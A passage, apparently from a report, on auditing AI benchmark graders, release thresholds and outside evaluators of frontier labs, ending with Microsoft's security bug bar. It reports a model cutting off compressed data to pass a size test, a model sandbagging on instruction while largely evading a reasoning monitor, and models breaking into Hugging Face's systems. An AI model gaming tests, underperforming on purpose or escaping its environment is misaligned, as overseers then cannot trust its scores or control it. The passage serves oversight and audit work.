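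An auditor who has measured both error rates can reverse the calculation:

p = (observed rate − b) / (1 − a − b)

This works only if the grader makes errors at the same rates for every model, and in practice the rates can differ a lot.

### Three graders for the same attempts

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of grader matters. In its test, a model must find a flaw in a browser engine or the Linux kernel and submit an input that triggers it. A simple grader accepts any input that crashes the flawed version of the program. A stricter one also requires the repaired version to run cleanly on the same input. The researchers' own grader is a language model that looks at what happened on the flawed, repaired and latest versions and decides whether the intended flaw caused the crash. The researchers corrected its verdicts by hand.

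GPT-5.5 attempted 137 Linux flaws and, according to the corrected verdicts, triggered 106 of them:

| Grader | Correct answers accepted, of 106 | Wrong answers accepted, of 31 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 106 | 10 | 84.7% |
| Crash before the repair, clean run after it | 50 | 2 | 38.0% |
| Language model with three versions | 99 | 3 | 74.5% |
| Corrected by hand | 106 | 0 | 77.4% |

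The strict grader rejected more than half of the correct answers, which is enough to put a model with a true pass rate of 77% below a 50% threshold. In some cases the official fix left a related fault in place, so the input still caused a crash. In others the fixed version stopped for an unrelated reason, such as a problem with the test setup.

The errors also affected some models more than others, so no single pair of values for a and b could correct all of the scores. On flaws in V8, the simple grader raised GPT-5.5's count from 49 to 58 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 23 to 42. The strict grader removed the most successes from the strongest models.

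Across all the models, 99.1% of the answers that the language-model grader accepted were correct, and it accepted 97.2% of the correct answers. Lee and colleagues found no errors in its verdicts on browser engines. But OpenAI, which had used the public grader to test GPT-5.6 Sol only on browser engines, concluded that the grader could not trace crashes to their causes accurately enough. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an agent that reads the model's transcript and checks whether repairing the intended part of the program stops the submitted input from working. OpenAI reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainers.

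OpenAI did not publish how many verdicts the change reversed, so the size of the error is unknown. Lee and colleagues measured their grader's accuracy on GPT-5.5 and weaker models, but a stronger model may trigger flaws in ways that are harder to attribute. A grader's accuracy may therefore need to be measured again for each new model.

### Reference solutions that stop working

Before its release, Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated review and deliberate attempts to cheat it. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of defective tasks. Buchanan and colleagues investigated and eventually repaired 28 tasks, 12 of which had broken since release because a software package, website or online service had changed. Rerunning each task's reference solution exposed all 12. The cheaper AI reviewers they tried often disagreed about which tasks had this fault.

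The same check can reveal resource limits that are too tight. The environment was at fault in 29% of the repaired tasks, for instance because a correct solution barely fitted within the memory or time limit. The researchers' rule was to give the reference solution and the grader at least 1.5 times the resources they needed.

A change in test conditions can also make a sound task impossible. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran the repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, under security restrictions like those in a large company. Only 50 of the 89 reference solutions still worked. They wrote new solutions for another 32 tasks and concluded that the restrictions made the remaining seven impossible. Without this check, failures on those seven tasks, nearly 8% of the test, would have been counted as weakness in every model.

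A working reference solution shows that at least one answer can pass. It is weak evidence that the tests grade other answers correctly, especially on SWE-bench, where programmers wrote most of the tests to go with the official fix. It also helps to grade an empty submission, because a test that passes on unchanged code is no evidence that a model has solved the task.

### Correct solutions that fail

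OpenAI's February 2026 report on memorised tasks also contained an audit of the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The company chose 138 of the 500 tasks because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

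OpenAI found flaws in 59% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited. It picked tasks that a model often failed, and a bad test is one reason for failing, so bad tests were probably more common in this group than in the rest of the benchmark. The audit therefore shows only that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16%, are flawed. The 362 tasks outside the audit are clearly possible, since o3 solved them consistently, but OpenAI did not examine whether their tests also let wrong answers through.

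If no honest solution could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, which is the minimum count, a model could score at most 83.6% without having memorised the original fixes. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Under those conditions, a model could have passed a quality gate of 85% only by having memorised some of the fixes, and a developer could have spent months trying to improve a model whose score had little room to rise.

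In 49 of the 82 flawed tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of solving the problem. One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs so that it uses type hints, the notes programmers add about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

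In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description did not ask for. One of these tasks comes from a code change that fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function. The model receives a description of only one fault, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed because of the other two.

Some graders reject correct solutions only under certain conditions. On one Terminal-Bench task, every model in Davidovich and colleagues' restricted environment failed all its attempts. Many had built the required tool correctly in the folder where they had permission to write, but the grader checked a different one. When the researchers made the grader accept that folder too, the task's pass rate rose from 0% to 80.6%. They broadened five graders in this way, and pass rates rose on two of the five tasks. This added 36 passes in about 3,200 attempts,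 or roughly one percentage point. A grader fault can therefore invalidate the results on one task while barely changing the overall score, although one point can still matter for a model near the threshold.

### Wrong solutions that pass

Weak tests are harder to notice because nobody complains when a solution passes. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that looks for them. For each attempt that passed, an AI agent breaks the task description into requirements and looks for any that the model's code may violate. It also looks for signs of cheating, such as code that hard-codes the values the tests expect. When it suspects a fault, it writes a new test, which counts only if the reference solution passes it and the model's solution fails it. A second agent then decides from the task description alone whether the task required what the new test checks.

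This second check is necessary because two correct programs can behave differently. Other researchers compared models' patches directly with the official fixes and reviewed cases where the two differed. They could confirm that the model's patch was wrong in only 28.6% of those cases.

The system rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passes, or 34.4%, which lowered the overall pass rate from 50.6% to 33.2%:

| Benchmark | Passes checked | Share rejected | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
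|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |

Excluding DeepSWE, which dominates the total, lowers the share of rejected passes to 18.6%. The result for SWE-Bench Pro may matter more for release decisions, because OpenAI had recommended that benchmark as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. All the attempts on SWE-Bench Pro were by GPT-5.6 Sol, and the audit lowered the model's score from just above 50% to well below 50%.

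In one rejected solution, the model plainly cheated. The task required a program to save compressed snapshots that took up less space than a full copy. The test compared only the sizes, so the model cut off the end of the compressed data, which made it smaller but unreadable. Other rejected solutions contained ordinary mistakes. In a task about replacing parts of a list, one model's code worked except when the new values came from the same list, a case the official tests didn't cover.

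Yao and colleagues count a solution as a failure whether it omits a special case or deliberately corrupts data. That is reasonable under a strict reading of the task, but the difference would matter a lot to a customer. DeepSWE's tasks are also long and have many requirements, so an auditor has more chances to find one that the model missed. Its high rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean that its tests are worse than SWE-bench Verified's.

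Strengthening the tests before seeing any model's work would not have solved the problem. An existing system that does this caught only 9.9% of the bad passes that TestJack found on the three benchmarks where the researchers compared them. Many faults depended on how a particular model solved the task, which is a reason to repeat the audit for each important new model. The full audit of those three benchmarks cost roughly $26,000, or about $9 for each pass checked, which is a small sum for a developer deciding whether to release a leading model.

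### What the transcripts reveal

A grader that checks only the final result doesn't show how the model reached it. OpenAI's staff read transcripts and found a leak in the company's retired protein-binding test, where a variable name containing "single_true" revealed the number of correct answers. Astra scored 0% on that test, so an auditor who investigated only suspiciously high scores would have missed the leak.

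Some exploit tests check transcripts as part of grading. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues use a judge to reject flags captured through the wrong flaw. The judge uses the full record of the attempt and every file the model produced, and it also rejects a flag if the model reproduced an exploit that was already public. ExploitBench's grader doesn't check transcripts, which is how Astra got credit for the wrong flaw. Google relied on experts to read the records of Gemini 3 Pro's shortcuts.

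Models under test have also acted outside the test environment, so auditors need to examine activity on connected systems too.

Transcripts of failed attempts help show whether a model lacked ability or time. More than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time, with the share ranging from 18% to 68% depending on the harness. In Lee and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 22.3% of the V8 tasks but 61.1% of those it finished within the 90-minute limit. The second figure may overstate the model's ability, since the tasks it finished were probably easier. But the first figure is weak evidence that the model could not do the work, because 67 of its 103 attempts were cut short.

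Reading transcripts is a poor way to catch a model that fails on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, though the same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra hiding its abilities. It did not report that Astra had underperformed on purpose without being told to.

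Outside testers may have less of a model's reasoning to read. The UK AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing when it tested the model on long simulated attacks.

### Repairing the test and rerunning the models

Buchanan and colleagues found that some of the repairs users proposed for Terminal-Bench only loosened a check until a particular answer passed, which can hide a fault without correcting it. Their rule was that the grader should accept any solution that satisfies the task as written and reject any that does not. For example, one task asked the model to speed up a database query, and the grader failed any solution that changed the database file by even one byte, although the instructions didn't mention this restriction. The researchers kept the restriction and added it to the instructions.

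The researchers then reran 19 combinations of model and harness on both the old and new versions. The ranking hardly changed (correlation 0.958), but some combinations moved by up to three places. On five tasks, the pass rate rose from 15% or less to above 50% after repairs, mostly to the grader. These five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change across the 28 repaired tasks. Scores on some other tasks fell because the researchers had closed loopholes that let wrong answers pass.

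A stable ranking reassures a customer choosing between models, but whether a model passes a fixed threshold depends on its score. If repairs raise most scores by several points, a model can pass without any change in its abilities. The threshold therefore needs the same kind of adjustment as it would for a new set of tasks. Davidovich and colleagues kept the original verdicts alongside the repaired ones so that others could see what each repair had changed.

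### The bias of checking only failures

OpenAI looked for flaws in tasks that a model often failed, while Yao and colleagues checked only attempts that passed. Each method finds mainly one kind of error. The earlier example of 1,000 attempts, with a true rate of 70%, shows the effect:

| What the auditors check | What they correct | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 64.5% |
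| Only the 355 failures | 70 correct answers that the grader rejected | 71.5% |
| Only the 645 passes | 15 wrong answers that the grader accepted | 63.0% |
| Both | All 85 errors | 70.0% |

Checking only failures for errors can only raise a score, and checking only passes can only lower it. A developer that wants to release a model therefore has a reason to check failures under a quality gate and passes under a capability trigger, and it could do so while reporting every verdict accurately. Staff may also introduce this bias unintentionally, because people tend to investigate disappointing results.

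The same problem affects the corrected figure for SWE-bench Verified. Of 1,000 attempts, 805 originally passed. Yao and colleagues rejected 61 of those passes, which lowered the score from 80.5% to 74.4%, but left the 195 failures unchanged. If 61 of those failures (31%) were in fact correct, the errors would cancel out and the original score would be right. OpenAI's findings make this quite possible, so 74.4% is better read as a low estimate than as the model's true rate.

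The remedy is to check random samples of both passes and failures. Suppose the auditors in the example examine 100 of the 355 failures and find that 20 were correct. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 13% to 29%, so the grader probably rejected between 47 and 103 correct answers in all. Counting those answers as passes would add between 4.7 and 10.3 percentage points to the pass rate. If the threshold falls within the resulting range of pass rates, the auditors need a larger sample.

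Buchanan and colleagues describe a review of this kind on another collection of tests. Their automated system flagged 14 of 34 randomly chosen tasks, and human reviewers then checked all 34. The reviewers confirmed 12 of the 14 flags and found faults that the system had missed. One task had a wrong reference answer, another had a grader that gave inconsistent verdicts, and a third had two plausible answers. Reviewing only the flagged tasks would have shown how often the system raised false alarms, but not what it missed.

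### Errors in the audit itself

Auditors also rely on software and judgement, and both can be wrong. On Terminal-Bench, the automated system flagged only 71% of the tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired, and 43% of the tasks it flagged were not among those repaired. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because the system helped to draw up the list of repairs. Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version of their audit, which finds faults in a few solutions to a task and then checks every solution for the same faults. The full audit agreed with only 49% of the cheaper version's rejections. They attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions, which leave what a model had to do open to dispute.

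Some audit errors don't show in the results. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the mistakes they made while auditing five safety benchmarks with two small models. They edited the questions and checked whether the scores changed only when they should. On two benchmarks, one type of edit never reached the models, which were given the original questions instead. An auditor who saw only the unchanged scores would have concluded that the models coped well with the edits. On a benchmark about stereotypes, the software treated the stereotyped sentence as the right answer, so a score of 99% that looked like almost perfect fairness meant the opposite.

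Li and colleagues introduced one of the errors while fixing another. Their new scoring code checked only the 50 words with the highest predicted probability of coming next. When neither possible answer was among them, the code defaulted to the more common answer. The results looked plausible, and the researchers noticed the fault only because they inspected the underlying values after a rerun.

The study was small, and none of its benchmarks involved coding or exploits, so it can't show how often such errors occur in the audits described above. It does show that a repair needs its own test. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a record of every fault, including how the auditors found it, how it changed the scores, whether a repair introduced it, and a test that fails on the old code. Auditors can also plant known faults in a benchmark and count how many their method finds, though this works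 only for faults that somebody has already thought of.

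## Who checks the developer's decision, and what do they need to see?

A developer picks the tests, runs them, interprets the scores and decides whether to release the model. Outsiders who want to check that decision have three separate jobs: repeating the tests, checking whether the scores support the conclusion about what the model can do, and checking whether the developer then did what it had promised.

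A team that checks a release decision for one kind of problem can easily miss others. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 46 of 100 exploit tasks, just under its 50% threshold, and releases the model with ordinary safeguards. Another team might repeat the test and find that the model solves 58. The score might instead be right, but the tasks might be so much harder than most real attacks that a model scoring 46% is already dangerous. The developer might also have promised a second round of tests before release and never run it.

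### What an auditor needs on file

Most of the records that would reveal such problems exist only inside the company.

| Record | Job that needs it | Error that nobody can see without it |
|---|---|---|
| The line, and the date when the developer set it | Checking the promised action | The developer moved the line after it saw the score. |
| Every run, including excluded ones | Repeating the test | The developer reported the most convenient of several scores. |
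| Harness, token budget and other settings | Repeating the test | A weak set-up kept the score down. |
| Exact model version | Repeating the test | The developer tested one version and released another. |
| Training environments similar to the test | Checking the conclusion | The score reflects memory or narrow practice. |
| Transcripts | Checking the conclusion | The model took a shortcut, refused or ran out of time, or the grader was wrong. |
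| Reasons for the decision, with dates | Checking the promised action | The developer ignored evidence, or acted later than it had promised. |

A developer that leaves runs out of its report can change the verdict even if every published number is accurate. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, and the capability threshold is 50%. In a single run, the model has about a 13% chance of scoring below the threshold by luck. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to about 51%. A team that repeated the test once would probably get a score near 55%, but it could not tell whether the developer's lower score came from luck or selective reporting.

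Staff may have a good reason to exclude a run, such as a server crash. An auditor can judge the exclusion only if the log records the reason and whether staff excluded the run before or after they saw the score.

### Irregular's separate tests of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular ran its own tests when it worked with OpenAI to assess GPT-6 Astra. Reusing a developer's tasks repeats any errors in them, whereas a separate test can expose those errors. Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Irregular's ten long attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Astra also solved 20 of Irregular's 22 short tasks at least once. All three results are consistent with OpenAI's own, so a quirk of OpenAI's tasks is unlikely to have produced the improvement.

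Irregular judged that attackers could use Astra to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, even though it had not succeeded against fully hardened ones. The model had found unknown flaws in targets including a widely used database system and an up-to-date mobile device.

Irregular's summary omits the number of attempts per challenge, the token budget and the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. Those details matter most for the seven hardest challenges, none of which Astra solved. Even if these were independent draws from a larger set, solving none of them would be compatible with a true solve rate of up to 35%. If Irregular allowed only a few attempts at each, the result is even weaker evidence that Astra can't do such tasks.

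Nobody outside can rerun the challenges either. Irregular leaves out the technical details because some of the flaws may still exist in systems people use, and it is reporting those flaws to the makers. Keeping the tasks secret also keeps them out of training data. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that repeatable tests and expert evaluators matter as well as access.

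The case for secrecy is stronger for exploit tasks, but a tester can withhold them from the public and still share them with other testers. It could let a second team run a sample of the tasks in confidence, then publish the tasks once the software's makers have fixed the flaws. Before the test, it could also publish a cryptographic hash of the task files, a short fingerprint computed from their contents. A later auditor could use the hash to confirm that nobody swapped or edited a task after seeing the results.

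### Checking the argument behind a score

A reviewer of a developer's argument about risk needs to see more than scores. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that addressed the risk of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automated AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on evidence that the public can't see.

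Outside reviewers can also judge whether a company has redacted too much. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and examined five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR would have worded the last label differently, but thought that disclosing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. Readers can't check this judgment themselves, but relying on METR is better than relying on the company that made the redactions.

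Careful review takes time, and METR published its review of the argument about automated research on 8 May 2026, about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as significantly more capable. The review came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6, the model it was about, but it could still improve Anthropic's argument for later models.

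Reviewers on short visits can face more material than they have time to analyze themselves. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' work often left out key details or was wrong. METR's list of reviews includes a different exercise, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

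One option is to separate the review from the launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a fixed month instead of a release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. This approach also addresses an objection to pre-launch testing in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues that tests of a finished model just before launch miss dangers that arise while only the company's own staff are using it, and reveal little about the company's procedures.

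A developer could combine the two approaches. Outsiders would review its tests and argument in depth a few times a year. Before each release, they would check only whether the new model is still within the limits the argument assumed. If it isn't, the release should wait for another full review.

### What outsiders may see and publish

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and a company understand about the company's systems. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, the METR staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit,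 is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work within the company: Apollo Research, METR, and the research labs Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI agreed different terms with each. The table compares four of the arrangements at the two companies.

| Outside team | What it may see | What it may publish | What the company may block |
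|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what Anthropic's risk staff see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings on risks, incidents and practices | Details in narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may publicly dispute a cut |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | What Anthropic approves | The whole publication |
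| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, some alignment tests and many transcripts | A report on released models | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, and that even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work. Someone checking a pass rate can do without the architecture, but the training environments matter far more, and Anthropic accepts that evaluators need to know how it trained its models.

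The OpenAI terms leave larger gaps, though the assessors can tell readers where the gaps are. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises a public account of what the team asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected the team's conclusions. The unredacted report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of Apollo's agreement. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined.

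In the four OpenAI assessments, Apollo is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers, METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce is examining the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of the assessments is about exploit scores. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the programme but points out that nobody in it is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI judged that Astra met its Critical threshold in cybersecurity, but this phase gives no outsider the task of auditing how it applied that threshold.

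OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

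The disagreement grew in early December. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, called this a misrepresentation. He said that the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more (Infobae, *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría*, 2026). Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell how much of the dispute is about access and how much is about the wording of the agreement.

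Evaluators with deep access tend to be less independent. Both companies choose their own evaluators, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic's conditions rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But METR is there by invitation, while a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company. A reviewer with no ties to the company and no access to it would have almost none of the records in the first table. Deep access is worth having as long as the company can't block an unfavourable conclusion and the evaluator publishes the terms.

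### Did Anthropic publish its Mythos assessment on time?

A dispute over Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it can be to check even a simple promise. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required the company to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its latest risk report if the model was significantly more capable and was deployed publicly. The policy also required this discussion within 30 days of the date Anthropic "determined" that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

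Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. Some partner companies had it for several weeks before 7 April, when Anthropic announced the model publicly and published its risk discussion. A blog post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the partners' early access was already a public deployment, so the discussion came weeks late. Its main evidence is that Anthropic, in the model's system card, cited the rule on public deployment as its reason for publishing, although the model was still available only to selected organisations.

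A commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that any member of the public can use the model, which wasn't true even in April. On this reading, no duty arose, and the passage in the system card may be left over from an earlier draft or from a plan for general release. Another commenter answered that Anthropic should stop making ambiguous commitments if it doesn't want people to hold it to ones it didn't intend.

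Whether Anthropic broke the 30-day rule is less clear. It published 42 days after internal use began, but it missed the deadline only if it had determined by 8 March that the model posed significant extra risk. The policy did not specify when Anthropic had to make that determination. Anthropic later described the risk from a misaligned Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which could support either answer. The post argues that Anthropic probably broke the rule on public deployment and that the 30-day case is unclear. Anthropic did not reply in the discussion.

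An auditor with internal records could find out when each partner received the model and whether anyone made a determination before 8 March. That might settle the 30-day question, but not the question of what counted as public deployment, which the policy never defined. The post's author doubts that this delay did much harm, but worries that a company that misses an easy deadline may also break a harder promise, such as one to stop development.

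### How specific are the promises?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, graded the policies of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, the researchers gave a score, the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would score 54%, so practices already in use could close much of the shortfall.

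The researchers wanted each company's thresholds to state the greatest risk it would accept and to pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards, so that reaching the first requires meeting the second. Every company scored below 25% on stating the risk it would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. They also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and an auditor can't show that a company broke a promise to consider something.

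The researchers also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. A public list of revisions helps only if it highlights what the company removed. Obsolete found that Anthropic's main version history did not flag the company's decision to drop its 2023 promise to define safety levels in advance. A marked-up document linked from the same page did discuss the change. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, so in many cases their policies don't commit even their own staff to checking.

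The study graded policy documents, so it doesn't show whether companies with detailed policies follow them, or whether companies with vague ones test their models carefully anyway. The scores also depend more on whether a commitment is present than on whether it is good, and some companies have since rewritten their policies. Even so, the study is good evidence of how much an outsider could hold these companies to.

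### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and those that sign its Code of Practice must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Code requires them to define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached, but companies choose the tests and numbers. Signatories must also arrange independent outside tests, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

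A company's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random sampling keeps the company from picking its most flattering transcripts. But if the model took a forbidden shortcut in 10% of its attempts, five samples would miss it 59% of the time.

California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models that only their own staff use. As enacted in 2025, the law doesn't prescribe capability thresholds, but a framework must describe how the company sets and assesses its own. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons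 for the change.

Neither text turns a particular pass rate into a legal limit. SB 53 does make a company's own framework enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, though the SaferAI researchers note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to write vaguely, because a developer that commits to a 50% threshold is easier to fine than one that commits to act "as appropriate". A regulator could counter that by requiring every framework to state its tests, its thresholds and the date the developer set them.

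In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of that commitment. California sued OpenAI that November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Unlike METR, Apollo and Transluce, a court can order a company to hand over internal records.

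## How do software security teams decide that a product may ship, and what carries over?

Long before anyone sold language models, software security teams needed rules for which faults should stop a release, because nobody can remove every fault from a large program. The best-known rules are based on the worst known flaw or the weakest attacker who could break in, and an average score measures neither.

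### Why Microsoft gave up averaging

Microsoft's product teams follow a set of steps called the Security Development Lifecycle. In an early version, anyone who reported a security flaw rated it from 1 to 10 on five qualities: how much damage it could do, how reliably an attacker could repeat the attack, how easy the attack was, how many users the flaw affected, and how easy it was to discover. The flaw's score was the average of the five ratings.

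Sullivan (2010), in *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010*, gives an example in which a developer and a tester rate the same flaw in a website's administration page very differently. The developer thinks that an attack takes great expertise, that few people use the page and that it is hard to find, and rates the flaw 3.8 overall. The tester knows that tools on the internet automate the attack, that the few affected users are administrators and that the page's address is easy to guess, and rates it 10. They justify their damage ratings in the same words, but the developer's rating is 5 and the tester's is 10. If the developer had found the flaw first, there is a good chance the team would have shipped the product with it.

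Microsoft replaced the ratings with a lookup table, the bug bar. Whoever reports a flaw records what an attacker could achieve with it, whether it affects a server or a user's own machine, and who could trigger it. The table then gives a severity of Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. In the tracking system that Sullivan describes, staff can give a flaw a higher priority than the table does, but not a lower one. Microsoft's own teams had to fix every security flaw above Low before release, even when the launch date was close.

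The table still contains judgements. Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, an illustrative version for other companies, rates some flaws as more severe if they affect a common feature, defined as one that is on by default or reaches more than 10% of users. But the company makes those judgements once, before anyone has a particular flaw or deadline in mind.

### One release through the bug bar

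Suppose a company is about to release a web-based invoicing program that passes 1,980 of its 2,000 tests, or 99%. Nineteen of the 20 failures are minor, such as a misaligned column. The other shows that anyone on the internet can run their own code on the company's server without logging in.

The security team looks up the flaw in a severity table and stops the release if the flaw is Critical. Microsoft's sample table gives that rating to a flaw that gives an attacker new privileges, affects a server, and is open to a remote, anonymous user.

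Fixing the 19 minor faults would raise the pass rate to 99.95% but leave the server just as exposed. The product could ship if only the serious flaw were fixed, even though the pass rate would then be just 99.05%. A pass rate weights every test equally, but an attacker looks for one weakness that works and uses it against every customer.

Small changes to the flaw would change its rating. If only logged-in users could exploit it, it would be Important, which still blocks the release. If it only leaked random scraps of the server's memory, it would be Low, and the product could ship under the rule that Sullivan describes. Microsoft's *Phase 5*, a 2012 guide to the release stage, is stricter on paper, since it doesn't allow a release with known flaws at any of the four levels. Microsoft also raises a Windows flaw's rating when the flaw and the system's normal behaviour together allow a more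 serious kind of attack.

### How a team gets a waiver

If the invoicing team can't repair the Critical flaw in time, under Sullivan's rule it must either delay the launch or remove the feature that contains the flaw. The 2012 guide also allows exceptions. A security adviser reviews the product, ideally four to six weeks before release, and can waive individual requirements if the overall risk is tolerable. If the adviser and the team can't agree, the adviser can't approve the release. The team must then meet the requirements or send a report on the risk to senior executives, including the one responsible for security across the company.

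Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* sets out a fuller process for exceptions. It acknowledges that no organisation meets all its security standards all the time, partly because raising a standard immediately puts some teams in breach of it. The same guidance tells companies never to relax the bug bar, which is compatible with granting exceptions if the bar itself stays fixed and a waiver records a temporary breach of it.

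Say the invoicing team removes the feature with the Critical flaw. It still breaks a company rule that every outside component must have an active maintainer. The component has no known flaws, so the team asks for a waiver:

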